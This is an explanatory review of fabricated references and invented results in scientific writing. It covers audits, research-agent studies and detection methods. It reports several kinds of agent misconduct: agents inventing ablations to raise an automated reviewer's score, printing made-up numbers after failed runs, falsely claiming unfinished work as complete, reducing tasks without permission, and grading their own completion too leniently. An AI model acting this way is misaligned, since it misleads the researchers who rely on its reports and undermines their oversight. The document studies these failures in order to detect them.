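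Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault:

| Fault | References |
|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details are mixed | 27 |
| A valid link or identifier leads to a different paper | 4 |
| The text contains unfilled placeholders | 2 |
| The title is plausible but does not exist | 1 |

Some invented references should have been easy to catch. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Other references required a careful check, such as one on power systems that listed nine people who had published together in 2020 but gave the wrong title, volume and pages.

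The 27 mixed cases show how much a total depends on the definition. One of them cites a real paper, *MuSR*, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it and names the wrong conference. Under the rule in the GPT-4o experiment, this would probably count as a real reference with errors. Zhao and colleagues' search would also accept it, because the title exists.

Ansari reports as a critical finding that all 100 references combined several kinds of fault. This is partly a result of the method, because one person gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. The categories also overlap, since a wholly invented reference nearly always has a plausible but nonexistent title. The paper's terms "deception" and "strategies" overstate the data, which contain no evidence of intent by the authors or the models.

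One of the invented references, to a paper called *Neuralrgb-d*, had already appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference in training and reproduced it. It is at least as likely that somebody copied it from the earlier paper. In either case, correcting the earlier paper didn't stop the false reference from spreading.

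### Errors that checking references would not find

A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than invented titles and harder to detect. They can't count such cases in their audit, because every cited title exists. Somebody has to read the cited paper and compare it with the claim, because no catalogue lists which claims a paper supports.

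*Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers* tries to measure a different fault in the text: paragraphs that do not fit the rest of the paper. Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori compared 36,422 paragraphs from 1,994 papers on language processing, dated 2020 to 2024, each with its paper's abstract. They called a paragraph inconsistent if it was incoherent or departed from what the abstract claimed. Two small language models, used in five different ways, voted on each paragraph, and the vote agreed with human judgement 85% of the time on a sample of 100.

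The share of papers with at least one inconsistent paragraph rose over the five years, most sharply between 2022 and 2023. But the number of paragraphs per paper in the data rose too, from 17.5 in 2022 to 21.8 in 2023. If each of $n$ paragraphs has the same independent chance $p$ of being marked as inconsistent, the chance that a paper has at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a $p$ of 5%, this rises from 59% to 67% between those two years even though the paragraphs are no worse. The researchers also sorted papers by the percentage of their paragraphs that were inconsistent, which is a fairer measure. This also showed more inconsistency in 2023 and 2024, so length doesn't explain the whole increase.

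The evidence that AI wrote these paragraphs is weaker. Three language models classified the inconsistent paragraphs from 2023 and 2024 using features such as predictable wording and a lack of personal voice. They flagged AI-written paragraphs in 86% of the inconsistent papers from 2023 and 76% of those from 2024. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the share may have fallen because AI text became harder to recognise, or because models now make fewer such errors.

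A third possibility is that the judges often mistake human writing for AI writing. People who checked 100 paragraphs agreed with the judges 82% of the time, but they used the same list of features, so the agreement doesn't show that either was right about who wrote the text. The researchers assume that people wrote the inconsistent paragraphs from 2020 to 2022, so they could have run the judges on those and counted any attributed to AI as false alarms. Without that test, 86% is implausibly high for 2023, when many of the published papers had been written within months of ChatGPT's release.

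## Papers by AI research agents checked against their records

Readers of a published paper can rarely see the work behind it, but a research agent leaves its plans, scripts, result files and a log of the commands it ran. Anyone who has these records can compare them with the paper.

In a typical system, a language model plans some experiments and writes code for them. Software runs the code and saves the results, and a model turns the saved results into a paper. The paper can depart from the work at any of these steps. Suppose again that a paper reports 84.2% accuracy for an image classifier and 81.7% without one component:

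| Step | What the records contain | How the paper can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list that includes the ablation | It reports the ablation as done, though nobody ran it |
| Code | A script that was meant to disable the component but leaves it on | It describes an experiment that differs from the real one |
| Run | An error message instead of a score | It gives a plausible 81.7% anyway |
| Log | A score of 81.7% on another dataset | It gives this score as the result of the ablation |
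| Write-up | Two correct scores on one dataset | It claims that the component helps with all images |

If the model that writes the paper has no ablation in the files or summaries in its prompt, it can leave the ablation out, request a new run if the system allows it, or invent a result.

### The AI Scientist and a missing baseline

In 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a research agent meant to automate the whole research process. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested it with GPT-4o. They gave it working code for a film recommendation algorithm, a small dataset of ratings and two ideas for saving energy, and the system added ten ideas of its own. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system wrote papers about the other seven. Four of those papers contained incorrect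 or hallucinated numbers, both for the experiments' settings and for their results. Beel and colleagues don't separate wrongly copied numbers from invented ones, so it is unclear how many of the four papers contain fabrications.

One of the experiments concerned cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data. It splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each part after training it on the rest. The standard method fixes the number of folds in advance, while a newer method, e-fold, adjusts it to save energy. The agent planned to try two, three, four and five folds, but its code used two every time. The agent also did not rerun the standard method, and e-fold appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, since e-fold can at best match the standard method with less computing. The paper's comparison was therefore a counterfactual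 about the study with no valid run to support it.

The agent had up to five rounds to edit its code. The length of the e-fold script stayed exactly the same after the first round, which suggests that the agent never corrected it.

In another paper, the claim was more of a problem than the numbers. The agent called its algorithm energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116 and the predictions improved. It did not discuss whether the one-second difference could be due to chance, or mention that the new version used more memory.

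The AI Scientist also has an automated reviewer, which recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections were weak evidence of poor quality. These results come from one small dataset and a 2024 model, and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Ablations invented to satisfy a reviewer

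The research agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built at the University of Tokyo, started with better material because it had a published paper and the code for that paper's method. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. It changed the method until the new version beat the original, ran ablations and wrote up the results. The system also converted the ablation results into finished tables, which greatly reduced copying errors.

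The agent had run real ablations and had their results, so the ablations it invented against its instructions did not replace a missing stage of the work. At least two of the three papers that the developers checked against the code and result files also described experiments that never took place. These are the clearest examples of hallucinated counterfactuals about a study, because the records show what the agent ran.

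The developers observed one way such passages arise. An automated reviewer commented on the first draft, and the writing agent then revised it. When the reviewer criticized the paper for having too few ablations, the agent often added invented ones, and the paper's review score went up. The reviewer read only the paper, so it could not tell whether an added experiment had been run.

The order of the work probably made this worse. The system finished its experiments before it began to write, so the writing agent could not run another ablation when asked for one. It could only refuse or invent a result, and only inventing one improved the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found the same incentive in benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

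The developers then told the agent not to invent data if a reviewer asked for a new experiment. It still tended to invent data unless it also had enough well-organised information about the real experiments. Even with both measures, the final papers contained the invented experiments described above.

Some papers with better review scores were less accurate. The agent wrote 18 papers, six for each of the three original methods, and the developers chose one of each six for closer study. For one method, they chose a paper that a separate automated reviewer had scored 6 out of 10. Others had scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the developers found more hallucinated numbers and claims when they read them. These few papers don't establish a general pattern, but a reviewer that never sees the records cannot penalise an invention that fits the rest of the text.

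### Numbers that match the records but mislead

The same project shows why tracing every number to a run is not enough. In one task, the agent had to distinguish pictures of known kinds of object from pictures of unknown kinds. The test code reads the two groups in separate batches, so all pictures in a batch have the same correct answer. The agent often wrote code that adjusted each picture's score by the statistics of its batch, which gives the method indirect information about the answer and produces a false gain. The resulting score would be in the log, and a paper could report it correctly. None of the three chosen papers used such a method, but the developers expect the problem to persist even as coding agents improve.

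Repeated attempts can also produce a misleading result. The agent had up to 50 trials to improve its method, and stopped at the first working version that beat the original. Suppose that every change is worthless, but that each trial has an independent 5% chance of beating the original by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%$$

(The 5% is invented for illustration.) The developers accept that some of the agent's improvements may be due to chance and may not work on other datasets. Readers can allow for this only if the paper gives the number of attempts. If it reports only the best run, every figure may be traceable, but the claim that the new method is better has much less support than it seems.

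The write-up can also misdescribe the code. One of the three papers describes a processing step that is only an option in the program, and the agent never switched it on. A checker would find the step in the code, so to discover the mistake it would also need to know which settings the agent used in the run.

### Invented data after a failed run

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, tested research agents on a wider range of subjects. They drew 201 research tasks from workshop topics at three leading machine learning conferences. Their own agent generates an idea, expands it into a proposal, runs experiments and then writes a paper. Claude Code, a coding agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the experiments.

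The best-known finding is that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in 80% of cases. Chen and colleagues tested the experiments on ten tasks, picked by hand to keep the work manageable. Only the idea and proposal stages covered all 201 tasks, so the 80% can't refer to the full set. If it refers to those ten, it means eight tasks, and even for a random sample the 95% interval would run from 44% to 97%. The figure also combines fabricated results with invalidated ones, so it doesn't show how often the agents made up data.

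Both the human reviewers and the LLM judges noticed that agents tended to produce fabricated or unverified results after an experiment had failed to run. An agent in that position still has to provide results for the next stage. A short script that prints plausible numbers will run without errors when the real experiment won't, and its output goes into a result file like any other. If the paper then quotes those numbers correctly, comparing it with the result file won't reveal the problem, so someone has to read the script.

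The later stages did not correct the earlier problems. Three models wrote papers from the results of the ten tasks, and the judges gave these papers average scores between 7.25 and 8.05 for clarity, but between 5.05 and 6.05 for soundness. A reader who judged these papers by their clarity would have overestimated their soundness.

### 135 papers on open problems

The largest of these comparisons used much newer agents. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up questions to 15 of their own papers. One question was how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published an answer to any of the questions.

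Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. For each problem, the agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and as much time as they wanted. For six problems, they also had eight powerful graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times and had it assess its own work. The instructions stated what a paper had to achieve and how the agent had to behave. For example, every number in the paper had to correspond to an entry in the logs.

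An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked the paper, code and logs against a list of questions written for that problem. A valid paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** nothing in it is fabricated or impossible to verify.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records contain everything the task requires.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the standard that the scientist set.

None of the 135 papers met all three. Only one was complete, a paper by GPT-6 Astra that also passed the integrity check, and none reached the scientist's standard. The integrity check alone failed 114 papers, for these reasons:

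| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that was never completed | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

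The categories overlap, and the 304 entries average nearly three per failed paper. The 68 papers that falsely claim completed work, half of all the papers in the study, are the closest match to the Jr. AI Scientist's invented ablations. The 85 papers with contradictory numbers may include many real values from the wrong run, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that misattribution was the most common fault of this kind.

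Only two papers presented fixed results as if they had been computed, both by agents whose models are openly available. That share is far below the 80% in *MLR-Bench*, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because the older figure includes every kind of invalid result and comes from different tasks.

### Why 114 failures are not 114 frauds

A paper failed the integrity check if it failed any item on the list. An agent that independently passed each of 20 items 97% of the time would pass all 20 with probability $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, so nearly half of its papers would fail. In practice, the lists differ from problem to problem, and faults tend to occur together. A failed item could be a serious invention or a wrong description of a setting that hardly affected the result. A paper also failed an item if the judge's four attempts at grading it split evenly.

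Lee and colleagues therefore also report how many papers passed at least 90% of the items:

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity item | Papers that passed at least 90% | Average share of items passed | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 | 97.8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 9 |
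| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

Under the more lenient rule, 31 papers pass instead of 21, so the strict rule accounts for only ten of the 114 failures. The choice of rule matters most for Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 90.4% of items on average but had only four papers without a fault. None of the 90 papers by the six agents at the bottom of the table passed even 90% of the items, so isolated slips do not explain their failures.

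None of this shows that the agents meant to mislead, since a mismatch between paper and code can occur when an agent changes its program late and doesn't update the description. Using test data during development is also a mistake rather than fraud, and human researchers make it too. The study includes no human-written papers on the same problems, so it can't show how many human authors would pass every item or how much worse the agents are.

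The agents differed enough to matter when choosing one. False claims of completed work appeared in one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers and in 12 of Kimi K3's. Newer models were not always better. In the Claude Opus series, the share of integrity items passed fell from 65.3% in version 4.8 to 59.5% in version 5, then rose to 90.4% in version 5.5.

GPT-6 Astra's lead calls for some caution because the same model was the judge and so graded its own papers. The researchers tried a second judge, but mainly to compare how consistent the two were. Four of GPT-6 Astra's papers failed, but the seven published categories of reasons contain only two entries for it, so at least two failures have no stated cause.

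Required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, which made it harder to establish what had happened. The missing items included training logs for each random seed and plans with timestamps showing that the agent wrote them before the final runs. Without the logs, readers can't distinguish real results from invented ones. A plan written after the results are known can't show which comparisons the agent had intended to make.

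### A completion check that reported 41 out of 41

To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 attempts. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for instance by treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it recognised a problem but documented it instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the task without permission. The researchers say they drew the sample from 105 papers by all nine agents, but 105 is the number that seven agents would produce. These proportions may therefore not apply to every agent in the table.

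In one example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, $n_k=6$ and $n_k=7$, but the script that started the experiments included them only at $n_k=7$. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all runs had finished, using the same script as the source for the list of expected runs. The program reported "41/41" and no missing output, although the four runs at $n_k=6$ had never started.

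Let $P$ be the set of planned runs, $S$ the set of scheduled runs and $D$ the set of finished ones. The program calculated the share of scheduled runs that had finished, but the agent needed the share of planned runs. If the schedule was otherwise the same as the plan, these were

$$\frac{|D\cap S|}{|S|}=\frac{41}{41}=100\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|D\cap P|}{|P|}=\frac{41}{45}\approx 91\%$$

The program worked correctly, and its answer was accurate for the schedule. But it could not find the missing runs, because any run absent from the schedule was also absent from the list of runs to look for. Checking again did not help because the agent kept relying on the result in later reviews.

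An error like this can lead to a false claim even if the agent invents no numbers. "We completed all planned experiments" would be false even if all 41 reported results were correct. Any statement about how the four families compare at $n_k=6$ would be a hallucinated counterfactual, unless the agent could infer it from the other runs. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the gap, as long as the agent had not rewritten the plan to match.

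GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, acknowledged its missed targets and included them in its paper. Its method beat the baseline when 80% of the data was used for training and 20% for testing, but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. It also did worse on all three new materials the agent applied it to. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent stopped looking for a better one, which Lee and colleagues count as a failure to backtrack. But the paper doesn't mislead readers about these results, and a researcher can use it to decide what to try next.

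Among papers by the same agent, those that took longer to produce passed about the same share of integrity items as those that took less time.

### An agent that checked the work of others

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much less misreporting in a smaller study. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting that a table of data has changed in character since a model learned from similar tables. The papers' authors then reviewed the results.

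A main agent, the orchestrator, could delegate work to subagents. In the logs, the researchers found five cases in which a subagent had hallucinated or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none of the false results reached the final papers.

Five out of five is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the five cases are independent, the 95% interval for the orchestrator's success rate extends down to 48%. There may also have been more than five misreports, because the count leaves out any that both the orchestrator and the researchers missed.

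The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. This doesn't directly contradict the finding of Kirgis and colleagues, who looked for attempts to hide or misrepresent work to support a more impressive conclusion. A paper also fails the integrity check if it describes its code incorrectly. The orchestrator may also have made a difference, as may the single script the agents supplied to reproduce all their results. With only two papers and so many differences between the studies, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

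The agents also reacted to criticism differently than the Jr. AI Scientist did. Automated reviewers repeatedly judged their drafts too weak to accept. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and one ran a series of stronger experiments that a reviewer had demanded. Unlike the Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent, these agents could still run experiments while revising. In the study of data tables, a late result seemed to overturn the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

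Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reason was overgeneralisation. In the study of data tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind exists. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had run the experiments and reported that they failed, but these experiments could not support a claim about signals it had not tried.

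## Methods that detect invented results, and their error rates

To check a reported accuracy of 81.7%, a reader needs something to compare it with. The simplest option is to ask the language model the same question again. Searching a catalogue of publications can reveal that a reference is invented, and the saved results of an experiment can show where a number came from. Each of these comparisons misses some errors and flags some correct claims.

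### Asking the model again

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. In a 2024 study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model group them. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "81.7%" and "it fell to 0.817" would count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

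$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version also uses the model's token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the result of an ablation that nobody ran:

| The ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Four say 81.7%, three say 81.2%, three say 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Nine say 81.7%, one says 81.2% | 0.33 |
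| All ten say 81.7%, in different words | 0 |
| All ten say that the ablation was not run | 0 |

Entropy is highest, at $\ln 10$ or 2.30, when all ten answers have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by this maximum, which gives the first row a score of 0.47 out of 1. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.09 would flag the first row and miss the second. No threshold can separate the last two rows, because the entropy is zero whenever all the answers agree, whether they are invented or true.

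The resampling experiments in *The Alignment Paradox* showed that repeated errors of this kind occur. Greedy decoding worsens the problem because it reduces the entropy of every guess to zero. The 2024 study sampled at temperature 1, where answers can vary, but it explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned them from false training data.

The study covered 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. Some false alarms came from how the method grouped answers. When asked when a British television service was launched, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Answers of "81.7%" and "about 82%" could cause the same problem.

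The models in these tests, such as Llama 2, are now old. The researchers also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes when given those passages. The scores therefore measure how models answer from memory, whereas a research agent should answer from its logs.

Longer texts add a further difficulty, because each claim depends on the ones before it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a series with the false claims directly after it, in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy on average, and there were nearly four times as many of them. This is consistent with snowballing, in which a model may be unsure about the first false claim but not about the sentences that build on it. The number of false claims a detector would miss also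 depends on whether entropy falls for true claims in the same positions, which these averages don't cover.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of computing time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a faster way to estimate semantic entropy, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the computing time by estimating it from the model's activations. Both methods still estimate the same quantity, so neither will flag an error that the model repeats in every answer.

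### Altering a statement

Counterfactual probing starts from the statement itself. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, had a model write altered versions of a statement, with a different name, date, number or causal direction, and then state its confidence in each version. If $s$ is the original statement and $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are the altered ones, the sensitivity is

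$$\text{sensitivity}(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\text{conf}(s)-\text{conf}(c_i)\right|$$

The idea is that a model which knows a fact will be much less confident in the altered versions. Suppose it gives "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" a confidence of 0.9, and gives the same sentence with 1988 and 1990 confidences of 0.1 and 0.2. The sensitivity is 0.75. For an invented ablation, it might give 81.7%, 81.2% and 80.9% confidences of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.58. The sensitivity is then only 0.035, which suggests that the model has no particular reason to prefer 81.7%. (These confidences are invented for illustration.)

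The formula is flawed because it does not account for which version of a statement gets the higher confidence. If the original statement is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988", one alteration may be the correct date. If the model's confidence then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the difference of 0.8 counts as evidence that the false statement reflects the model's knowledge. Feng's examples may show this effect. The Berlin Wall sentence with the wrong year has a sensitivity of 0.68, and the three other statements that the method flagged have values between 0.64 and 0.72. The paper says the method flagged one of them, about the length of the Nile, because its sensitivity was minimal, but lists the value as 0.72.

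Feng reports an F1 score of 0.816, compared with 0.786 for the best alternative, which checks whether repeated answers agree. The three test sets were small, with 100 questions and answers, 200 statements and 50 known hallucinations. Feng also chose the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that supplied the 100 questions.

The published scores are also hard to reconcile with one another. Let $P$ be a method's precision, $R$ its recall and $A$ its accuracy. For every false statement in the test, the method misses $1-R$ and wrongly flags $R/P-R$ true ones. All these errors together make up $1-A$ of the test, so the share of false statements must be

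$$\frac{1-A}{R/P+1-2R}$$

This comes to 48% or 49% for the four other methods in the comparison and 42% for counterfactual probing. These figures should be the same if all five methods had the same test, so either the tests differed or some scores are wrong. Given that doubt, the improvement of 0.03 is too small to be reliable. Counterfactual probing is a reasonable idea, but this experiment is weak evidence that it works better than asking the model again.

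### Looking up references

An invented reference is easier to expose because someone can look for the paper. The audits of published literature did this for millions of references, mostly to estimate how common fakes are. An editor or author checking one manuscript needs to know how often a tool is wrong about an individual reference.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a checker and a test for comparing it with other checkers. The checker extracts the title, authors, venue, year and any link or identifier from each reference. It first compares these details with references it has already verified, then searches the web, and finally searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A language model accepts the reference only if the title matches word for word and the authors match. It allows some variation in the venue and year, since a preprint may later appear in a journal.

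A reference counts as fake in this test even if the paper exists, as long as an essential detail is wrong. The researchers made 2,500 fake references by altering real ones. They changed the title in 1,000, the authors in another 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. A second set contains 467 faulty references that they found in actual manuscripts. Both sets also include correct references, so the test shows how often each checker rejects a genuine one:

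| Checker | Altered references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Faulty references from manuscripts caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. A researcher who tested it only on the first set would have thought its warnings completely reliable. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references resemble natural errors, because GPTZero caught 72% of each. Results from other tools do not support this. Mixtral, an older open model, caught 67% of the altered references but only 20% of the natural errors from manuscripts.

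When used through their web interfaces, the general-purpose models did not reliably search for a reference even when instructed to. Without a search, a model's verdict depends on whether the reference looks plausible, and invented references look plausible.

The new checker did best overall on both sets, but the same team designed it, built the test and wrote the rules for what counts as a match. The published scores combine all types of error, so they don't show whether the checker is better at catching a false title or a false author. The checker first compares each reference with those it has already verified, and if it finds one similar enough, it approves the reference without a search. A copy of a verified reference with one author changed might therefore pass.

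When faulty references are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. In the set from manuscripts, 14% of the references were faulty, and 75% of the checker's warnings were correct. If only 1% of 10,000 references were faulty, the checker would catch 95 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 510 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct. The checker would still be useful, because a person would have to check about 600 references instead of 10,000, but a warning alone would not be enough to accuse an author.

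A verdict of "real" or "fake" also gives an author little help with corrections, since a wrong DOI and a wrong title need different fixes. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) therefore labels each part of a reference separately and uses three classes instead of two. Its test includes 807 references from papers that the organisers of ICLR 2026, an AI conference, had rejected without review for fabricated references. *MuninAI* (2026) cites earlier work that found the DOI to be consistently the least accurate part of a reference. It also describes CiteTracer, a framework that checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

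### Finding errors in scientific prose

Most sentences in a paper can't be checked against a catalogue. In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) tested whether language models can find errors by reading the text. They took paragraphs from papers published between 2018 and 2021, before most authors had access to such models. GPT-4o mini altered a word or phrase, a sentence, or the content of the whole paragraph. For comparison, it also made harmless changes to other paragraphs. The dataset has 62,596 paragraphs.

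Six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had two tasks. In the first, they had to decide whether a paragraph contained any hallucination. In the second, they had to identify its type. These are the best scores for each kind of paragraph:

| Change to the paragraph | Best score for detecting an error | Best score for identifying the type |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97% (Mistral 7B) | 89% (Phi-4 14B) |
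| False word or phrase | 95% (DeepSeek-Qwen 8B) | 2% (Mistral 7B) |
| False sentence | 96% (DeepSeek-Qwen 8B) | 90% (Qwen3 14B) |
| False paragraph | 91% (DeepSeek-Qwen 8B) | 82% (Llama 2 7B) |

No single model comes close to all the scores in either column. DeepSeek-Qwen caught nearly every error because it flagged almost everything, and it passed only 7% of the harmless paragraphs. Its overall accuracy was 70%, lower than the 73% a program would have scored by flagging every paragraph. Mistral passed nearly all the harmless paragraphs but missed 74% of the false words and phrases. Phi-4 was the best compromise, passing 74% of the harmless paragraphs and catching between 82% and 87% of each kind of error.

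The second task was much harder. The best model overall chose the right type 43% of the time. All six models almost never labelled a false word or phrase correctly, so they would have given little help to a user who wanted to know which word to correct.

Natural errors may be harder to detect than these artificial ones. GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each altered paragraph, and the selection favoured those that differed most in meaning from the original. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that artificial errors lack the ambiguity of natural ones. An invented result in an ablation table, such as 81.7%, would probably be even harder to detect, because it fits the values around it and nothing in the prose contradicts it.

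### Numbers that cannot be right

Researchers were checking the numbers in papers long before language models were used to write them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues name two forerunners of their method, both from psychology. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in the same sentence. Its developers ran it on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. The GRIM test finds averages that are impossible for the given number of participants. If 25 people answer in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47.

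The same arithmetic can catch some invented accuracies. A classifier can't score 81.7% on 150 test images, because 122 correct answers give 81.3% and 123 give 82.0%. But with 1,000 images, 817 correct answers give exactly 81.7%, so the number passes the check whether or not anyone ran the test. Consistency checks are easy to run because they need only the paper, but they miss invented numbers that fit the rest of it. Checking whether an experiment produced a number requires the experimental records.

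### Where 53 unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had such records for the 135 agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown*. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
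| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

This leaves 211 reported results, of which 53 were unsupported. In 47 of those 53, or 89%, the value was in the files but belonged to something else. The sample overrepresented claims that the researchers' software had already certified, so the researchers weighted each claim by how many similar claims it represented. With these weights, the 89% fell to 81%.

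Some errors look like copying mistakes. One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its own method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different ablation. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its method, but the baseline had achieved that value. Others reported the result of one random seed as the average of three. Such mistakes can reverse a comparison even though every number in it came from an experiment.

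The 81% is weaker evidence for misattribution than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many numbers. When the researchers shifted 1,351 reported values by seven units in the last digit (0.4583 would become 0.4590), about 87% still matched something in the files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, chance alone would therefore produce about 46 matches, and there were 47. One paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, for instance, matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The copied baselines and standard deviations are better evidence, because those values belong to closely related quantities. The study shows that misattribution happens, but its percentages can't establish how much more common it is than fabrication.

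The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although only after the first had corrected four labels to fit the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the true number of unsupported claims may be somewhat higher.

### Tracing a number to its run

The simplest automatic test is to search the files for the reported value. It accepted all the traceable numbers, but also 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, depending on the sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model:

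1. **Match the value.** The checker collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. If the paper gives $d$ decimal places, an entry may differ by at most half a unit in the last place, or $\tfrac12\times10^{-d}$. The checker searches only files that programs wrote, such as tables and logs. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes.
2. **Score the context.** Let $C$ be the set of words around the number in the paper, and $E$ the set of words in the entry's label and file name. The score is

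$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

3. **Try decoys.** The checker repeats the first two steps with ten slightly different numbers, two to ten units higher or lower in the last digit.

If the paper has eight relevant words around the number, the entry has six, and they share three, they have 11 different words between them, and the score is $3/\sqrt{11\times8}$, or 0.32. The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower. Without the decoys, a wrong number could pass because the files contain many similar values with similar labels.

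One paper reported that the "half-chain entropy" of a quantum system rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The numbers differ by 0.00003, within the tolerance of 0.00005, and the shared words gave a score of 0.38. None of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the checker certified the number. The annotators also judged it traceable.

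For another paper's encoder result of 0.1000, a simple search would have found 24 matches. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just 0.01 below the threshold, so the checker did not certify the number. The annotators had labelled it "wrong source".

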